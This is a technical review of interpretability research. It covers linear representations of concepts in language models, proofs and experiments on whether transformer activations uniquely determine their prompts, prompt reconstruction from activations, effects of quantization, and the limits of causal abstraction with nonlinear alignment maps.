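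Jiang and colleagues assume that the map from combinations of concepts to tokens is injective, so each token determines the value of every concept. This guarantees that for every concept there are pairs of tokens that differ in that concept alone. The injectivity of A is a separate assumption, about activations. But m concepts have 2^m combinations, and each needs its own token, so a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens has room for only 16 concepts. Ambiguous words also violate the assumption about tokens, because "bank" can stand for two different combinations. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in real language models.

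They give two reasons why this setting produces parallel token differences. One is that, in texts that leave a concept open, the model may give the same log-odds for the concept whatever the other concepts are, which is correct if the concepts are independent. If u and v are two token differences for the concept, then u·h = v·h for the activation h of each of these texts. Therefore (u − v)·h = 0, and u and v have the same projection onto the span of these activations. The argument doesn't apply to texts that fix the concept, because one of the probabilities is then zero and the log-odds are infinite.

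The other reason concerns exactly those texts. Let h₁ be the activation for a text that fixes the concept as present, and h₀ the activation for one that fixes it as absent. For a token difference u, training should make u·h₁ very large and u·h₀ very negative. Jiang and colleagues simplify this task to minimising

exp(−u·h₁) + exp(u·h₀).

With h₁ and h₀ fixed, gradient descent makes u grow without limit. Its direction is known to approach the one that separates h₁ from h₀ with the widest margin. This direction depends only on h₁ and h₀, so all token differences for the concept become parallel.

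We can calculate this for h₁ = (1, 0) and h₀ = (0, 1), where the widest-margin direction is (1, −1). If u starts at (p, q) and the training steps are very small, then after time t

u = (ln(e^p + t), −ln(e^(−q) + t)).

Two differences start at (3, 1) and (0, 5), 72 degrees apart. By t = 1,000 they have reached (6.93, −6.91) and (6.91, −6.91), which are almost exactly parallel.

If training also adjusts the activations, and all the vectors start perpendicular with equal lengths, h₁ − h₀ becomes parallel to the token differences too. Steering vectors and probes then point the same way, so training would select one basis from the many that give the same predictions. The proof covers only this part of the training problem, and it relies on texts that rule out one value of the concept. If the correct probability is small but not zero, the best log-odds are finite and u doesn't have to keep growing.

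Jiang and colleagues trained models on artificial data with 3 to 7 concepts, giving each model as many dimensions as there were concepts. The concepts depended on each other in random ways, so the independence assumption didn't generally hold. The average cosine between token differences for the same concept was still between 0.97 and 1.00, and the average cosine between token differences and activation differences was about as high. Concepts remained linear when they left out some combinations of concepts or used the Adam optimiser, and reasonably linear when the models had fewer dimensions than concepts.

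In LLaMA-2, the alignment was much weaker, with cosines well below those in the simulations. The French–Spanish difference was the average difference in activations between sentences from a collection of books and their translations. As the theory predicts, it was more closely aligned with token directions for related language pairs than with those for other concepts.

These cosines use the ordinary dot product, which, according to the theory, should become meaningful through training. Gemma-2B doesn't fit this prediction, because the ordinary dot product between its token vectors didn't reflect the concepts' meanings. Training may produce parallel differences in many models without always producing a basis in which unrelated concepts are perpendicular.

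## Does a whole transformer keep all the information in its input?

Most of the linear maps in a transformer have a large kernel, and its nonlinear steps can also send different vectors to the same output. But a transformer receives only sequences of tokens, and there are finitely many sequences up to any maximum length. The whole network can therefore be injective on prompts (input texts) even though its parts are not injective on vectors. The final-layer activation at the prompt's last token matters most, because the model predicts the next token from it alone.

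Nikolaou and colleagues prove that if a transformer has real-valued weights drawn at random, with probability one any two different prompts produce different last-token activations. They also prove that training by gradient descent preserves this property.

### Four prompts in one dimension

A tiny network shows what kind of result this is. It has two tokens, a and b, which it represents by the single numbers p and q. For a prompt of two tokens, the activation is the last token's number plus w times the first token's number:

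- aa: p + wp
- ab: q + wp
- ba: p + wq
- bb: q + wq.

With p = 1, q = 2 and w = 0.5, the four activations are 1.5, 2.5, 2 and 3, which are all different. As a linear map from pairs of numbers to one number, the network has rank 1, and its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −0.5), so it is not injective on the whole plane. But each entry of the difference between two prompts is −1, 0 or 1, so the difference is never a non-zero multiple of (1, −0.5), and the map is injective on the four prompts.

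The theorem for transformers is similar, but it concerns a nonlinear function on a finite set of prompts and doesn't require any matrix to have full rank.

Two prompts collide when the difference between their activations is zero. For example, the activation for ab minus the activation for ba is (q − p)(1 − w), which is zero only if p = q or w = 1. The other pairs add the cases w = 0 and w = −1. The collisions lie on four planes in the three-dimensional space of possible weights (p, q, w). A plane has no volume, so the probability that weights drawn from a continuous distribution lie on any of the four is zero.

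### Why collisions have probability zero

The proof for a real transformer follows the same plan:

1. The last-token activation is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Matrix products, the softmax and common activation functions such as GELU are real-analytic. So is normalisation, thanks to the tiny constant that keeps its divisor above zero. Combining such functions gives another real-analytic function.
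2. For two prompts s and s′, let D(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token activations when the weights are θ. D is also real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
3. One setting of the weights with D(θ) > 0 rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, we can switch off the attention and feed-forward modules, so that the last activation is just a token vector plus a position vector, and choose these to be different. If the prompts differ only earlier, we can make one attention head copy the token at the first point of difference to the last position.

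For each pair of prompts, the weights that make the two collide form a set with zero volume. There are finitely many pairs, so the union of these sets also has zero volume, and random weights avoid every collision with probability 1.

The proof depends on the functions being real-analytic. ReLU isn't, because it is zero for all negative inputs without being zero everywhere. If a ReLU network sent two prompts through a single neuron, and both gave that neuron a negative input, it would output zero for both, and a slight change to the weights wouldn't separate them.

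Training could break injectivity if an update moved a whole region of weights onto the collision set. Suppose we train the tiny network's w with the loss (w − 1)²/2 and a step size of 1. Gradient descent then subtracts w − 1 from w, so every starting value becomes 1 after one step, and ab and ba collide. For a transformer, Nikolaou and colleagues show that this doesn't happen with step sizes between 0 and 1. The determinant of the update's matrix of derivatives is real-analytic, and they find weights where it is not zero, so it is zero only on a set with no volume. Everywhere else, the update is locally invertible, so it can't flatten a region with volume into a set without any. The result holds for any choice of training texts at each step, but only for a finite number of steps.

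This last condition matters because, with a step size of 0.5, the distance between w and 1 halves at each step but never reaches zero. After 50 steps, a distance of 1 has shrunk to about 10⁻¹⁵. The activations for ab and ba still differ, but training has in effect erased the order of the tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model losing information in practice.

Real training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) excludes clipped weights or gradients and low-precision updates from a similar theorem. If we clip w to at most 1, every larger value becomes exactly 1. Still, some evidence suggests that training doesn't bring the activations of different prompts together. When von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, the distances between the activations of the hardest prompts to separate stayed at about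 0.2 times the average length of an activation.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token activations of all pairs, about 5 billion for each model. They counted two activations as equal if they were less than 10⁻⁶ apart, and found no such pair. The smallest distances were:

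| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The distances grow with depth, but so do the lengths of the activations. Von Strauss found that in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, the smallest distances divided by the average activation length stay roughly constant across layers.

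Two random prompts usually have little in common, so they are easy to separate. For a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose activations were closest together and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. In Gemma3-1B, this gave more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision. However, these pairs differ in their last token, whose vector enters the last activation directly through the residual connection. Changing one token near the start of a long text would be a stricter test, because only attention can carry the difference to the end.

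Llama's vocabulary allows about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens, so any search can cover only a tiny fraction of them. The theorem is therefore the main support for injectivity, while the searches show how far apart the model's representations of typical texts are.

### Recovering the prompt

If each activation comes from only one prompt, we should be able to work out the prompt from the activation. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the activations at every position of one layer. The activation at position t depends only on the first t tokens, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first one until the model reproduces the first activation, then keeps that token and searches for the next.

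GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so this takes at most about a million trials for a 20-token prompt, even though there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. SIPIT also uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In a test with GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens, ten of them random sequences, it recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour.

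SIPIT can still recover the prompt when the activations contain small errors, as long as the error in each activation is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens at that position. In tests on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, it also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes SIPIT as reconstructing a prompt from the last token's activation, but the SIPIT experiments used activations from all positions, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovery from a single activation to future work. Recovery from one activation is much harder because a single vector must identify all the tokens, and we can't check them one by one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that even with all positions available, injectivity only guarantees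 that there is one correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

Badger tried to reconstruct texts from a single activation. He froze a trained model and trained a second network, the decoder, to rebuild each text from the model's activation at the text's last token. The table shows the share of tokens that the decoder got right.

| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
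|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 40.2% | 11.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 34.8% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 35.7% | 12.7% | 6.6% | 5.6% |

For a smaller transformer that Badger trained to predict the next token, the decoder got 5.0% of 512 tokens right, hardly more than the 4.7% it got for one with random weights. The size of the vector doesn't explain this, because when he trained an encoder and decoder together to reproduce texts of 256 tokens, they got 95% right.

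The low scores don't contradict the theorem, because a better decoder might recover more, but they do limit what we can conclude from it. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe or an inversion method fails, the reason isn't missing information. This is correct in real arithmetic, but if finding a piece of information requires an enormous search, the model's later layers probably can't use it.

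### What rounding does

Rounding can give different inputs the same activation even if the network is injective in real arithmetic. If the tiny network has p = 1, q = 2 and w = 0.001, the activations for aa and ba are 1.001 and 1.002, and both round to 1 in bfloat16.

Von Strauss tested rounding on up to 100,000 texts from film reviews and web pages. No two texts collided in bfloat16, or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

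The rounding method makes collisions more likely than they need to be. If R is the largest entry of any activation in a layer, b-bit rounding uses steps of

δ = 2R / (2ᵇ − 1).

If R = 15, the step is about 0.12 with 8 bits but 2 with 4 bits, so at 4 bits every entry between −1 and 1 becomes zero. One large entry can therefore erase the differences among all the small ones. Von Strauss acknowledges that outliers may exaggerate the effect and that a separate scale for each dimension could reduce it.

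Rounding the weights is different, because the activations can still take finely spaced values. When Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits, they found no collisions, and the smallest distances were about 1.5 to 5 times larger than before.

We can also calculate how much rounding is safe. If the two closest activations are a distance m apart, moving each by less than m/2 can't make them equal. Rounding moves each of the d entries by at most δ/2, and so the whole vector by at most √d · δ/2. There can't be any collisions if

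δ < m/√d.

For d = 4,096, the step must be less than m/64. The smallest last-layer distance for Llama-3.1-8B in the earlier table is 0.62, which gives a limit of about 0.01. Coarser rounding may also be safe, since the errors in different entries rarely all move two activations closer together.

The effect of longer prompts is less clear. Von Strauss divided the distance between two activations by the number of positions at which their prompts have different tokens. The smallest of these ratios fell as prompts became longer, but the distances to the nearest neighbour, relative to the activations' norm, stayed fairly stable.

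The ratio falls partly because of how it is defined. Two unrelated prompts differ in almost every position, so a pair of 512-token prompts differs in about 32 times as many positions as a pair of 16-token prompts. If the distance between the activations is the same for both pairs, the ratio is about 32 times smaller for the longer prompts. To find out whether a single token has less effect in a long prompt, we would need pairs that differ in only one token.

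### A limit from counting

Simple arithmetic shows that rounding must eventually cause collisions. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. Since

65,536 / 16.97 ≈ 3,860,

there are more prompts of any greater length than there are possible activations, so some of them must share a last-token activation. Llama-3.1-8B accepts prompts of about 128,000 tokens, which is 33 times this limit.

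Most of those prompts are meaningless strings of tokens, and ordinary text is much more predictable. The LLaMA 7B model in the erasure experiments had a prediction loss of 0.69 bits per byte. At about four bytes per token, this is 2.8 bits per token. A perfect code could therefore fit about 24,000 tokens of ordinary text into 65,536 bits, but nothing in training pushes an activation towards such a code.

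Even if two texts collide at the last token, attention can still read what the model stored at earlier positions when it generates more tokens.

The theorem escapes the counting limit because a real number can have infinitely many digits. But the activations must then crowd together. Suppose that all of them have length at most R, and that the smallest distance between two of them is m. Balls of radius m/2 around the activations don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius R + m/2. There are Vᵀ prompts of T tokens (here T is a power, not a transpose), so comparing volumes gives

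Vᵀ(m/2)ᵈ ≤ (R + m/2)ᵈ, and therefore m ≤ 2R / (V^(T/d) − 1).

For T = 4,096 tokens and d = 4,096 dimensions, m is at most 0.000016R. For 20,480 tokens, it is at most 6 × 10⁻²⁶R. Some pairs of long prompts are therefore so close together that no practical measurement could tell them apart.

### Why injectivity says little about concepts

If every prompt has its own activation, then the activation determines everything the prompt determines. In principle, we could make a table that lists every activation with the strength of "cat" in its prompt, and another that lists whether the prompt's number of letters is prime. We could do the same for a transformer with random weights, which is also injective.

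So we can't tell from injectivity which concepts a model has learned. When the linear map A is injective, it has a left inverse that recovers every concept by a fixed linear rule, even in combinations we have never seen. A nonlinear function that is injective on a finite set also has an inverse, but that inverse may be no simpler than a table that lists the input for each output.

One response is to look for the concepts the model uses in its calculations. Researchers often do this with causal abstraction, which tests whether a network's steps correspond to those of a simpler algorithm. Sutter and colleagues show that causal abstraction doesn't solve the problem by itself.

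### How to match a network to an algorithm

Suppose a network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs "same" or "different". We suspect that it stores x₁ at some layer and later compares it with x₂. To test this, we run the network on a base input and a source input. We replace the part of the base activation that is supposed to hold x₁ with the corresponding part of the source activation, then run the remaining layers. If we are right, with the base input 01 and the source input 10, the network now compares x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 1 and should output "same".

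Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The interchange accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

A variable may not correspond to particular entries of the activation, so we first apply an invertible function φ, called the alignment map, which turns h into a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to each variable. We swap the numbers assigned to x₁, then apply φ⁻¹ to get back to an activation. A method called distributed alignment search trains φ to maximize the interchange accuracy.

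Most studies require φ to be linear, usually multiplication by an orthogonal matrix. If we swap k numbers, the new activation is then

h′ = h + P(h* − h),

where h is the base activation, h* is the source activation, and P is the projection onto a k-dimensional subspace. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, we can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, under these assumptions:

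- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- From every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to arrange the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.

Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem supports the second assumption for transformers, at least in real-number arithmetic. The softmax bottleneck could violate the third assumption, although the search for unreachable tokens found none in the language models tested.

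### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

The network with two bits shows how this is possible. Suppose its activation is (x₂, e), where e is 1 if the bits are equal and 0 otherwise, and the later layers output "same" whenever e is above 0.5. This layer has already compared the bits, so the later layers don't use x₁. Even so, we can find a φ that gives perfect interchange accuracy.

Let φ turn each activation into a pair whose first number is x₁ and whose second number labels the input:

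| Input | Activation | After φ |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 01 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 10 | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| 11 | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |

Swapping x₁ from the source 10 into the base 01 gives (1, 2). No input produces this pair, so we can set φ⁻¹(1, 2) to (5, 1), from which the network outputs "same", as the algorithm requires. The other new pairs are (1, 1), (0, 3) and (0, 4), and we can send them to (6, 0), (7, 1) and (8, 0). A suitable φ exists because an invertible function on the plane can match any eight different points to any other eight. This φ makes the network agree with the algorithm because we chose the values of φ⁻¹ to give the algorithm's answers.

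A linear φ doesn't have this freedom. If we swap one number along a direction q = (q₁, q₂) of length 1, two tests with the source 10 are enough to rule out every choice of q:

- With the base 00, e becomes 1 − q₂². The output should be "different", so q₂² must be at least 0.5.
- With the base 01, e becomes −q₁q₂. The output should be "same", so −q₁q₂ must be above 0.5. But for a vector of length 1, this product is never above 0.5.

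Swapping both numbers also fails, because the network then gives the source's answer. With linear maps, the test correctly rejects the hypothesis that later layers use x₁ from this activation. A positive result therefore depends on the assumption that the network stores its variables linearly.

### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem only establishes that a suitable φ exists. Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find one. For the nonlinear maps, they used reversible neural networks, which are invertible by design.

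One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, here "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and the two smallest never learned the task.

Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't solve the task, so the result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees, and the map itself must have learned much of the computation. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy on the task and came close to 100%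 only at the end of training.

In another experiment, a small network took two pairs of vectors and decided whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps found the result of each pair's comparison well in the early layers but much less accurately in the third. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy even before the network was trained.

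But one proposed algorithm, which copied the whole first vector and did everything else in a single later step, did not match in practice. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the nonlinear maps were too small.

### Can we restrict the map in another way?

Linear maps may miss a variable that has a nonlinear representation, but if we allow nonlinear maps, we may learn nothing about the network from a match. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

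An obvious compromise is to allow nonlinear maps but limit their complexity. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks addressed the same problem for probes, and random networks can serve a similar purpose here. If a map succeeds on a random network, its success on a trained one is weak evidence about what the trained network represents. This test rules out the eight-layer map but doesn't determine which simpler maps we should trust. Linear maps follow the model's own progress, which seems to favour them. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

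Another reply is that a genuine match should generalise to new data. The map in the two-bit example is a list of answers, so it gives no output for inputs that aren't on the list. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the sentence task, the interchange accuracy on the new names was low. This test is useful, but its result depends on what is new, since the maps for random models succeeded on new sentences that contained familiar names. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the model might represent word order in a way that the map didn't learn from the training names.

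We could also require each variable to have its own place in the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents a variable, and describes a stricter definition that gives each variable a separate block of numbers. But in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, every variable already has a separate block after we apply φ, so this requirement doesn't help unless we also restrict φ.

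*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends causal abstraction and treats the choice of map as a choice about which interventions count as evidence. It also reports that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model uses in nonlinear form. Models represent the days of the week on a circle, but a linear map can still pick out the plane containing it. This suggests that the restriction to linear maps has done little harm so far, although the evidence is weakened by the fact that researchers have mostly searched with linear methods.

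Linear maps can also give misleading results. Choosing a 2,048-dimensional subspace to swap in a 4,096-dimensional activation means setting about 4.2 million numbers, so the map can easily overfit. In some of Sutter and colleagues' tests, the linear map's interchange accuracy was higher than the model's own accuracy.

*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can connect unrelated features so that they appear to be the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. This risk is greater with more flexible linear maps than with rotations, but rotations fail on some tasks that need more flexibility.

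The difference between representation vectors and probe vectors explains how this can happen. If φ is any invertible matrix, swapping one number gives

h′ = h + (b·(h* − h))a,

where a·b = 1. The map reads along b and writes along a. Suppose the first number of the activation is 1 or −1 for the subject's gender, and the sign of the second determines the form of the verb. With b = (1, 0.1) and a = (0, 10), replacing a gender of −1 with 1 adds 20 to the second number, so the verb can change. With an orthogonal matrix, a and b are the same vector of length 1, and the swap adds at most 1 to the second number. That isn't enough to change a value of −1 to a positive one. To expose the false connection, we can change the subject's gender in the text itself and check whether the verb stays the same.
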